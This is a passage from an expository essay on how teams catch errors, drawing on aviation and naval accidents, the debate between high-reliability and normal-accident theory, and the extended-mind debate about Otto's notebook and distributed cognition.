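A plotter on the Palau could compare a fix with the ship's projected position. The Emirates pilots had no comparable expectation against which to check their take-off figures. In the previous two months, they had flown several types of aircraft at take-off weights between about 150 and 370 tonnes, and all four had seen settings very similar to the wrong ones in the same type of aircraft. The two operating pilots said that take-off figures had become "just numbers".

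The pilots had no clear warning during the take-off until it was almost too late. Their instruments showed the aircraft's speed, but not how quickly it should have been accelerating. All four thought the acceleration felt typical of a heavy A340. The captain selected full power with less than 60 metres of runway left.

The ATSB suggests a change to the laptop that would depend less on pilots' attention. Pilots could enter the weight without fuel, the weight of the fuel and the total, and the laptop could check the addition. On this flight the first two were 226.6 and about 135 tonnes, so a total of 262.9 would have been obviously wrong. This check would catch many typing errors, but not a mistake in the loading figures themselves.

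Such errors have happened at more than one airline. Two studies of accidents and incidents found at least one serious case a year of wrong take-off settings. The worst killed all seven people on a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004.

### Losing track of who is steering

A wrong digit can also put a ship aground. Johnson describes a container ship that had three qualified deck officers besides the master and followed the same route every week. Whenever the ship settled on a new course, the officer on watch plotted its position. At 0243 the ship was meant to turn to 237°, but the autopilot was set to 257°. The officer plotted the position as usual, and about 45 minutes later the ship ran aground at full speed.

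The plotted position was little use because the ship had only just started on the wrong course. At 15 knots, a 20° course error would take a ship almost four nautical miles off its track in 45 minutes. A second fix a few minutes after the turn could have revealed the error with plenty of time to correct it.

The crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain had much less time. On 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait when the crew came to believe they had lost steering. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the boating magazine PassageMaker, which reprinted findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

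The crew had accidentally transferred the steering to another control station. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* states that they were using a backup manual mode that allowed unilateral transfers. Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* reports that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, and that the crew could have steered the ship throughout. Unequal power from the two sides of the ship and a brief rudder movement from a station at the stern contributed to the turn.

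The crew were therefore looking for a fault in equipment that worked. The Diplomat (2017), summarising the Navy's investigation, reports that they lost critical minutes doing so, and that their supervisors failed to recognise the real problem. The plotter on the Palau also began by looking for the wrong kind of fault, but he could try out lines on the chart until he saw a pattern. The McCain's crew needed to know which station had control, which they could not have learned by checking the ship's position.

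Experience may even have misled some of the sailors on watch. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, several had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls. Having done a colleague's job helped senior sailors on the Palau, but such experience is less useful if the equipment was different, and it can give people false confidence.

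The destroyer's crew did not warn nearby vessels that they thought they had lost steering, although their emergency procedure required it and people outside the ship might have helped. The tanker's crew saw the destroyer turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead. The ships collided within three minutes of the turn. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

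### How often pilots catch errors

Accidents are a poor guide to how often checks fail, because nobody investigates the flights on which the checks worked. Dismukes and Berman's study of 60 ordinary flights gives a better idea. They divided the 899 deviations from procedure they found into three kinds. The first kind involves *primary procedures*, which are those for operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems or planning its descent. The other two involve the checks themselves.

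| Kind of procedure | Departures | Caught or discussed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Primary procedures | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Of the departures that someone corrected, the other pilot caught 63% and the pilot responsible caught 17%. Air traffic controllers and other people caught most of the rest. The two pilots together caught only about one in seven of all departures, including those that no one corrected.

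Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the flying first officer's departures from procedure, while first officers in the same role caught 12% of the captain's. This fits the idea that people are better at catching mistakes in work they used to do. But first officers may also notice a captain's mistake and say nothing. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed too minor to mention.

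Many of the departures were minor. In 137 cases, the monitoring pilot left out the call "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude, or made it only after an automatic chime had given the same warning. Excluding these cases would raise the share of departures caught to at most 21%, so they explain little of the low rate.

Some deviations were more serious. On 11 flights the aircraft did not meet the airline's requirements for a stable approach, such as the right speed and engine power. Eight of these crews continued past the point where the rules required them to abandon the landing. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown.

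Other studies found higher rates. In a 1999 study by Klinect and colleagues, observers on airline flights reported that crews caught 36% of errors, and in a 2006 simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli, crews caught 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their rate was lower partly because they recorded even very small departures. Their rate for primary procedures, 35%, is almost the same as the 1999 figure, so much of the difference between their study and the 1999 one could come from what the observers counted.

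### Which errors they catch

Psychologists often distinguish three kinds of error. A *slip* is a correct intention carried out wrongly, a *lapse* is a failure to do something, and a *mistake* is a wrong intention. The crew in Melbourne made all three. Typing 2 for 3 was a slip, leaving out the spoken comparison was a lapse, and correcting the flight plan instead of investigating the laptop was a mistake.

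In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) classified the errors in 245 incidents reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. About 41% were lapses, 39% were mistakes and 20% were slips. In the reports that identified who detected the error, air traffic controllers caught 53% of the errors, the person who made the error caught 24% and the other crew member caught 19%.

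These figures can't show how often crews catch each kind of error. Alexander notes that pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for violations that a controller has already seen, so errors caught by controllers are overrepresented. A pilot who corrects a slip immediately has nothing to report. *Altitude deviations*, a study of ten such reports, describes the cockpit as a system that can detect and correct its own errors, and examines how this sometimes fails.

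The small number of slips therefore suggests that pilots catch most of them early. This is consistent with a 1984 laboratory experiment by Allwood, described by Alexander, in which people solving statistics problems detected 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one.

Lapses are harder to notice because there is no action whose result could look wrong. When crews did detect a lapse, they most often found it during a routine check. If the lapse is itself a missed check, crews rarely have another routine check to reveal it, which may be why the crews that Dismukes and Berman studied caught almost none of their skipped verifications. Interruptions may be especially dangerous because the errors they contribute to are hard to notice. In Alexander's sample, they contributed to 20 lapses and no slips.

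### Why the Navy teams' record looks so much better

Seifert and Hutchins reported that Navy navigation teams caught virtually all their errors. In airline cockpits, 18% of departures from procedure were caught. Part of this gap exists because the researchers counted different things. Almost two thirds of the cockpit departures were failures in using checklists or monitoring. A ship's plotter who forgot to compare the depth with the chart would also have missed a check, but the ship's position could still be right.

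A bearing error is more like a wrong setting in a cockpit, because both leave a number or a line that someone can see. Airline crews caught about half of their wrongly configured systems and 14 of 18 errors (78%) involving the autopilot control panel. The second rate is much closer to the Navy's result, although 18 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Another difference is that Berman recorded departures whether or not the pilots noticed them, whereas the Navy researchers could easily have missed errors that nobody corrected.

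Suppose a team makes 100 errors and catches 60. If the researchers notice all 60 corrections but only four of the 40 uncaught errors, they will record 64 errors and conclude that the team caught 94% of them. Nobody knows whether the Navy studies had a bias this large, but people can miss many of their own errors at work. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them.

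The navigation task also makes errors easier to catch. A bad bearing usually shows on the chart within seconds, and if the team misses it, another fix soon follows. In Melbourne the crew calculated their take-off settings once, and the next test of those settings was the take-off itself. Navigation teams are also larger than cockpit crews, and many of their members have done each other's jobs.

Differences in counting therefore explain a large part of the gap, perhaps most of it. The available figures don't show how much of the rest comes from errors the researchers missed and how much from a real advantage of navigation teams. A study could measure this by comparing every fix a team plots with a satellite record the team can't see.

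## Aircraft carrier flight decks and the dispute over what makes organisations reliable

Nobody counted the errors that got past the Navy's navigation teams, but there is an estimate for one job on its aircraft carriers, setting the *arresting-gear engines*. When a jet lands on a carrier, a hook under its tail catches a cable stretched across the deck, and these engines, which sit below the deck, resist the pull of the cable until the aircraft stops. For every landing, sailors must set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is set for one that is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

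Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that the carrier Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing in April 1987. Those landings required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost the ship an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the US fleet in twenty years. The researchers concluded that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

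At that rate, an average ship would have about a 37% chance of making a million settings without a serious error. Enterprise's clean record therefore doesn't show that its crew was better than other crews. The rate for the whole fleet is more impressive, although it relies on sailors' memories.

### How a carrier lands its aircraft

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, in 1984 the three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. Researchers now call these *high-reliability organisations*. The group also studied air traffic control and an electricity grid, but carriers seemed the least likely to succeed. On a busy day, a carrier's crew made 600 to 1,000 engine settings, enough for 150 to 250 landings. Much of the crew was young and inexperienced. Half the officers left each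 year, and almost the whole crew changed every 40 months.

Rochlin and colleagues think this turnover helps make the ships reliable. Procedures have to work for people who have never met, and almost everyone has to teach as well as learn. New officers question old habits and long-serving petty officers defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining details that a settled team might stop noticing. But the air traffic controllers and the electricity company relied on stable, experienced teams and also had few accidents. So high turnover can't be necessary for reliability, and it may just be a problem that carriers handle well.

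The evidence that practice improves reliability is a little better. Before a deployment, a crew spends many weeks training together, first with single aircraft and then with more at a time. One ship lost two weeks of this training to save money and had to finish it during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. The researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. However, the crew had both less practice and harder work, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed to the risks.

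The checks on the arresting gear overlap. Its four engines are in separate compartments and a different team sets each one by hand, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. A wrong instruction from the control tower would be a common-source error, because all four teams would follow it. As extra checks on the tower, people in two different places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to routine reports but react almost instantly to anything unexpected. Many of them know the jobs they are listening in on, as senior sailors did on the Palau's bridge.

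The ship has a steep hierarchy, but on the flight deck authority belongs to whoever sees the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor must stop flight operations if there is good reason to, without asking a superior first. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flights mostly by negotiating with each other, and rarely need a senior officer to settle a disagreement.

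A carrier has no room for spare departments, so it relies on people who can take over each other's work. This requires slack, because units that normally work at full capacity cannot take on the tasks of a unit that fails.

### Acting with the whole landing in view

Required checks only partly explain reliability. Airlines require them too, yet the pilots Dismukes and Berman observed sometimes gave the correct reply without looking. Weick and Roberts (1993) argue in *Collective Mind in Organizations* that reliability depends on how people on a flight deck fit their actions together, which they call *heedful interrelating*. They take the idea of heed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the word to mean acting attentively, carefully and critically.

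McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011), in *Low Heed in Organization Theory*, summarise the three activities involved. People contribute by doing their own tasks, represent the system by keeping in mind how everyone's tasks fit together, and subordinate their actions to that picture by adjusting them to suit the joint task.

Suppose a sailor is ordered to set an engine for a heavy aircraft just after hearing that a light one has moved to the front of the queue. A sailor who thinks only about the engine will set it as ordered, following the procedure perfectly, but one who is thinking about the landing will ask which aircraft is coming next.

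*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes an incident that shows what heed adds to a list of procedures. A sailor reported losing a tool. The report grounded all the aircraft, and the ship commended the sailor for making it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine that sucks it in, so a carrier can reasonably order its crew to report every loss. But often only the person who lost the tool knows it is missing, and reporting it means admitting a mistake and stopping everyone else's work. A sailor who thinks the job is to repair one aircraft can finish the repair and keep quiet. To see why the tool matters, the sailor has to think about engines other people are responsible for.

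The commendation suggests a simpler explanation, that people report mistakes when their superiors reward them for it. Both explanations could be true, but one incident can't show how much heed contributes beyond the incentive.

Heed is also hard to measure. Weick and Roberts predict that organisations make fewer errors as heedful interrelating increases. But it is easy to find inattention to the joint task after an accident and to overlook it when nothing went wrong. A fair test would have observers rate a crew's heed before they know how its work turned out.

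More heed may also make some checks less independent, as when a bearing taker knows what number to expect. McKinley and colleagues apply the idea to their own academic field and find a related advantage in low heed. Scholars who pay little attention to each other's work duplicate effort and leave theories untested, but they are also freer to explore. The trade-off is different on a flight deck, where low heed leads to expensive accidents.

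### Why Perrow expected accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. He developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that two features together make a system prone to accidents that nobody can fully prevent. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that there is so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because he saw them as a result of the system's design, even if they were rare.

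At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor's core melted. Their actions made sense given what they believed. The Palau's crew also misunderstood their problem at first, but they had time to plot 38 bad lines and then work out what was missing.

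Perrow's argument directly challenges Rochlin's group. A sailor's authority to stop flight operations helps only if someone recognises the danger in time, and Perrow argued that in some systems nobody will. He also thought extra safeguards could make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can fail and new ways for parts to affect each other.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow's theory because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan looked for near misses and found many.

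One of them began with a safeguard, a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a communications failure. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in an attack.

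Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's verdict that the military performed worse than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Sagan blamed the problems on the limits of what any organisation can do, not on incompetence. This supports Perrow but doesn't settle the dispute. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. Telling which requires knowing what stopped each incident. An incident stopped by a safeguard counts partly in the organisation's favour. At Thule, by contrast, the radar's safety depended on luck, because it rested on where an aircraft happened to fall.

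### How extra safeguards can backfire

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan 2004), he warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added guard can defeat the whole system (*common-mode error*), guards may rely on each other and do less themselves (*social shirking*), and people who feel better protected may take more risks (*overcompensation*).

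A simple model shows how a common-mode error limits the value of extra guards. Suppose that each guard independently misses one intruder in ten. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that any given guard is secretly helping the intruder, and that one such helper is enough to let the intruder in. With *n* guards, the intruder's chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ).

| Guards | Intruder's chance of success |
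|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.50% |

The second and third guards greatly improve security. After that, each new guard is more likely to help an intruder than to catch one whom all the others missed.

Shirking can cancel the benefit even sooner. If two guards rely on each other so much that each misses 32% of intruders, together they miss about 10%, the same as one careful guard. The first officer in Melbourne relied on later checks in a similar way.

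Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of overcompensation. Its booster rockets had two rubber seals at each joint, one behind the other. Managers thought the second would hold if the first failed, which made them more willing to launch in cold weather. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail too.

A computer simulation of a generic security system in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Such a simulation can show that guards could make a site less secure, but not that they do. Bunn makes a similar reply to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, and Sagan accepts it. The arguments show that the number of guards needs careful thought, but more guards might still improve security substantially. In the model above, an owner with one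 guard should hire another.

Redundancy can also hide faults on a carrier, because a wrong setting that someone corrects in time is not a reportable incident, so nobody records it. Suppose the teams set one engine in 1,000 wrongly and the checks miss one in 1,000 of these errors. One setting in a million will then be wrong and go uncorrected. If the teams make ten times as many errors, that rate rises to one in 100,000. The ship would still have a 70% chance of completing a typical deployment, which involves about 35,000 settings, without an uncorrected error, so its record could look perfect even though its safety margin had shrunk. Counting the corrected errors would reveal the change within days.

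### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson and colleagues, who take an engineering approach, think both sides confuse reliability with safety. *Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time under given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never operates is safe but produces nothing.

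The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows that a system can fail even if all its parts are reliable. When the lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals. Engineers expected these signals, and the legs were working normally. But the software, as its specification required, treated the signals as a sign of touchdown and shut down the engines too early. A backup computer running the same software would have done the same. To prevent the accident, someone had to consider the legs and the software together.

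The same can happen with people's decisions. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could seem reasonable to the person making it, but together they led to the accident. If so, checking each decision separately would not have been enough.

This criticism applies to both theories. Rochlin's group emphasised redundancy, which protects against random failures of individual parts but not against design mistakes. Perrow was right about this limit, but he overlooked ways to make a system safer without adding redundancy. For example, designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

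Perrow's theory also fits the accident figures poorly. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. Mining ranked fairly low on his chart but has always been dangerous. He admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct mistakes.

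They think that carriers also have more slack than Rochlin's group recognised. The group observed carriers in peacetime, when officers could delay, divert or cancel flights without serious consequences. Giving people the power to stop an operation is safest when stopping doesn't create another danger. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could safely have the power to stop a landing, because an aircraft that climbs away from a carrier usually enters almost empty sky. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

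Parts of the operation are still tightly coupled. Once the hook has caught the cable, nobody can correct the engine setting, and an aircraft that is low on fuel and far from land can't wait for long. Most of the slack comes before the crew commits to a landing. In an essay on a forest fire, Weick reports that people who avoided accidents on carriers made sure they had a way out before they started anything.

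### Whether success shows what caused it

Rochlin's group chose organisations with good safety records and described how they worked. Leveson and colleagues object that this can't show which practices produced the records, because organisations that had accidents may have had the same practices. Some habits in a successful organisation may do nothing. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an artillery drill with a step that nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses, which the artillery no longer used.

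A good record in one task may also be weak evidence of reliability in another. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, and that these may not represent the whole. For example, Enterprise, the carrier with no aircraft lost to a setting error, ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, not long before the 1987 article appeared. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that an unusually demanding exercise contributed.

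Better equipment explains some of the improvement in safety. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. These totals aren't adjusted for changes in how much the Navy flew. Carriers gained angled flight decks and better landing aids, some of them after 1954. An angled deck lets a jet that misses the cables fly off again without hitting the aircraft parked ahead, however heedful the crew is.

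### Conditions to look for

Both sides accept that a system is safer if its checks can't all fail for the same reason and if it has slack, such as extra time, distance or people with capacity to spare. They also agree that accidents are easier to prevent when people understand how the parts affect each other. The high-reliability researchers said that the people they studied knew almost everything technical about their work, while Perrow was most worried about systems in which nobody could know that much. Anyone can look for these conditions in a system before it has had an accident.

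They disagree about how far people can make up for a condition that is missing, and about what a good record proves:

| Question in dispute | More hopeful answer | More doubtful answer | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people handle interactions that nobody foresaw? | Yes, if they keep the joint task in view | Often not in time | Whether they can see effects beyond their own task before it is too late to act |
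| Do extra checks reduce the total risk? | Yes, when they overlap | They can add failures and make people careless | Whether a check can cause harm, and whether anyone counts the errors it catches |
| Should whoever is closest to a problem decide what to do? | Yes, because they know most about it | Only if they know enough about the rest of the system | Whether a local decision, such as stopping, is safe for everyone else |
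| Does a long record of success show that the practices work? | It is good evidence | Luck, slack or better equipment may explain it | Whether similar systems with the same practices have failed |

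## Otto's notebook and the dispute over whether the system itself thinks

Researchers can study how reliable a crew is without deciding whether the crew itself thinks. Hutchins left that question open when he wrote that a cockpit remembers its landing speeds, but some philosophers make a bolder claim about individuals. Their *extended mind* thesis is that things outside a person's body can literally be parts of that person's mind. The dispute bears on reliability because, under the thesis, a tool counts as part of someone's mind only if that person normally trusts it without checking.

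### Inga and Otto

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

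Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, just as most people believe many things they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry serves the same function for him as memory does for Inga. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there instead. If notebook entries can be beliefs, the two men believe different things even though their bodies are identical.

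The argument rests on what Clark later called the *parity principle*. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of thinking when it does a job that everyone would call part of thinking if it happened inside the head.

A real example is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling blocks to fit them into gaps. Kirsh and Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a block by 90° on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a block to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button replaces some of the imagining. Clark and Chalmers compare this with a brain implant that turns images as fast as the game does. Most people would call the implant's work thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

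Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. They find Otto's case convincing because of four features. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth feature, since a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it, perhaps through subliminal perception. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's reply to critics some years later, lists only the first three.

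### Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, believe that human thinking doesn't cross the skin, but they accept that a process outside the skull could in principle count as cognitive. They compare this to digestion, which in some spiders takes place outside the body.

Adams and Aizawa's best-known objection is that being connected to a process is different from being part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* calls ignoring this difference the *coupling-constitution fallacy* and illustrates it with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

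Clark's best reply is that Otto and the notebook form a system in which the entry functions as a belief. Nobody claims that the notebook itself thinks, he says, and a single neuron doesn't think either. This answers the joke, but both sides still need an account of what makes a process cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established one. In a further reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark blames much of the quarrel on failures of communication.

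Adams and Aizawa propose two requirements. The first is that cognition must involve *non-derived content*, or content that doesn't depend on convention. The ink marks in the notebook refer to a street only because people agree on what such marks mean, whereas Inga's memory needs no such agreement. Clark answers that people can reason by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that these circles also get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Similarly, people couldn't have pictured cars before someone invented them, but that doesn't make the picture's meaning conventional.

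They may be right about the circles, but they concede that they don't know how much of each cognitive process must have non-derived content. The requirement excludes the notebook if it is a separate process, but not obviously if it is part of a larger process that includes Otto's brain, which has plenty of such content. Anyone applying the requirement must therefore first decide whether the notebook belongs to the larger process, which was the original question.

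The second requirement is that cognitive processes should work in similar ways, so that a science can find laws that cover them. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, but a notebook has no such tendency. Adams and Aizawa doubt that one science could cover memory, photo albums, address books and strings tied around fingers. Clark replies that the processes inside the head may be just as varied, since conscious seeing and the visual control of movement may work quite differently. He thinks the important similarity is in how retrieved information guides a person.

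This similarity explains why both Inga and Otto go to 53rd Street, but it is less useful for explaining mistakes. As Clark himself notes, an experimenter could give someone a false memory of a car's colour but could not change a written note in the same way. Notes are instead vulnerable to forgery. Anyone who wants to make Otto more reliable needs to know such differences, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

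The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that a more cautious view, called the *embedded* view, explains as much while assuming less. According to *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?*, this view holds that a person's surroundings can influence cognition but aren't part of it. On this view, Otto believes that the address is in his notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only after reading it.

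Clark and Chalmers think it is needless to add that Otto believed the address was in his notebook, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory. Adams and Aizawa respond that a convenient explanation can still be false, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. The added belief can also be useful. If Otto left the notebook at home, he would presumably go back for it, and the natural explanation is that he believes the address is in it. When he has the notebook with him, the shorter explanation works just as well, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either side.

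Critics also worry that this view would extend the mind without limit. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a library or the whole internet might be part of someone else's. The conditions rule out most such cases. Clark says a book in his home library would fail them, and so would looking things up on Google with a phone, because people don't automatically accept what they find. In 1998 he and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

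Another person could pass the test. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, and his wife Nell supplied them at 36 consecutive national championships. Clark and Chalmers accept that some intermediate cases will have no definite answer, which seems reasonable because many useful concepts have vague edges. But because the limit depends on trust, devices become better candidates for being part of people's minds as people trust them more, even if the information on them is no more accurate.

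### A crew has no single owner

Otto's notebook, if it is part of a mind, is clearly part of Otto's, but a chart that several sailors use belongs to no one sailor's mind. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, uses this difference to distinguish his approach, distributed cognition, from Clark's extended mind. He treats the extended mind as one kind of cognition, in which a person at the centre uses something outside, and distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, including the interaction of many neurons inside one brain. Distributed cognition doesn't assume that a system has a centre, so researchers have to find out where information flows most densely, and some systems turn out to have several centres or none.

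Hutchins accepts that no experiment could prove or disprove distributed cognition, because it is a perspective that makes no empirical claims. Researchers can test only the hypotheses they form while using it, and he counts the extended mind as one of these. Researchers who use the perspective therefore assume that a crew's cognition is distributed and discover only the details, such as which number a check depends on.

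One of his examples is a queue. The line records the order in which people arrived, and each person leaves it after being served or giving up, so nobody has to remember the whole order.

Hutchins and his colleagues also tracked both pilots' eyes in a Boeing 787 simulator. The first officer read out the next two points on the route while following it on a paper chart. Meanwhile, the captain looked at the blank space on the computer screen where the next name belonged. The first officer then turned to the keypad and looked at the same space. Hutchins thinks that such patterns affect how likely a crew is to notice an error, though he gives no figures. When both pilots look at the screen, they are more likely to catch a typing mistake, but neither is looking at the chart.

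Shalizi thinks Hutchins goes too far when he writes as if the whole system had representations. He sees the chart as an external representation for the quartermaster, not an internal one for the ship. An idea in a brain can't be assigned to any one neuron, he says, but he found nothing in Hutchins's material that couldn't be assigned to one person. He adds that Hutchins's observations fit ordinary cognitive science, which can treat a sailor's colleagues as part of the sailor's surroundings.

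The queue comes closer to what Shalizi wanted, since the full order may be in nobody's head. But anyone who looks along the line can see the order, so Shalizi could call the queue an external representation too. The fix cycle shows that a team can compute a position, but a team can do that even if every number and line is a representation for some particular sailor, so the cycle doesn't answer him either.

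Adams and Aizawa would say that Hutchins studies naturally occurring computation, and that only some of it is cognition. Someone who multiplies 347 by 957 on paper and someone who does it mentally both get 332,079. But the first person also uses a pencil, and the marks on the paper have meaning only by convention. On Adams and Aizawa's view, only the steps inside the head are cognitive. Hutchins could accept this description and still use the word "cognition" more broadly. Apart from the choice of word, Adams and Aizawa predict that science will find general laws about processes in the brain, but not about people combined with their tools.

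Sociologists have a different reason to be sceptical. They studied how people divide work long before cognitive scientists did. An account of the bridge could leave out words such as "computation" and still describe accurately what the sailors did. The vocabulary is more useful for analysing errors. Following one value through all its forms shows, for instance, that every speed marker in a cockpit depends on the same weight, which an account of the pilots' duties could easily miss. However, an accident investigator could trace the weight the same way without calling the cockpit a cognitive system.

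The philosopher of science Ronald Giere takes a middle position. He accepts that cognition can be distributed across people and instruments, but thinks that only people know things. On this view, a navigation team and its equipment together work out the ship's position, but only people, such as the plotter and the captain, know it.

The Emirates take-off in Melbourne shows why it is awkward to say that a cockpit knows or believes something. If a belief is whatever guides action, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, the cockpit believed the laptop's wrong weight while its flight computer had the right one. Giere's view avoids this puzzle. Investigators can ask which figures each pilot had seen and what each believed, which they also need to know to prevent another accident.

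### Trusting and checking

Clark says that for the notebook to count as part of Otto's mind, Otto must not feel he has to keep double-checking it. If someone began to tamper with the notebook and Otto became cautious, it would stop being part of his mind. But crews are reliable partly because their members check each other's numbers. Relying on a tool without double-checking it, as Clark requires, can therefore make its errors harder to catch.

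The wrong address in Twin Otto's notebook meets all four conditions, because it is always available, easy to find and automatically accepted, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. The conditions describe how a person relates to information, and none of them requires the information to be true. This isn't a flaw in a theory of belief, since people can have false beliefs, but it means we can't infer that a tool is reliable from the fact that it has become part of its user's mind.

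The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a related objection, which Clark discusses. Sterelny argues that other people can reach notes and instruments, and some may want to deceive, so people guard against outside information in a way that they don't guard against their own memories. Clark replies that people often don't guard against outside information. In experiments on *change blindness*, viewers of a short film miss large changes in the scene while they are attending to something else. He suggests that people treat a stable scene as a store of information that they don't need to memorise. In his view, the less a person guards against a source, the more it works like a part of that person's mind.

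This may describe people correctly, but low defences are appropriate only when the source is safe. The Emirates captain had few defences against the laptop's incorrect figures when he typed them into the flight computer.

A crew can benefit from both checking and trusting by doing them at different times. On an MD-80, the pilots check the speed markers during a checklist and rely on them later, on final approach, when the flying pilot has no time to question them. For those few minutes, a marker closely resembles Otto's notebook because it is in plain view and the pilot both set it and trusts it.

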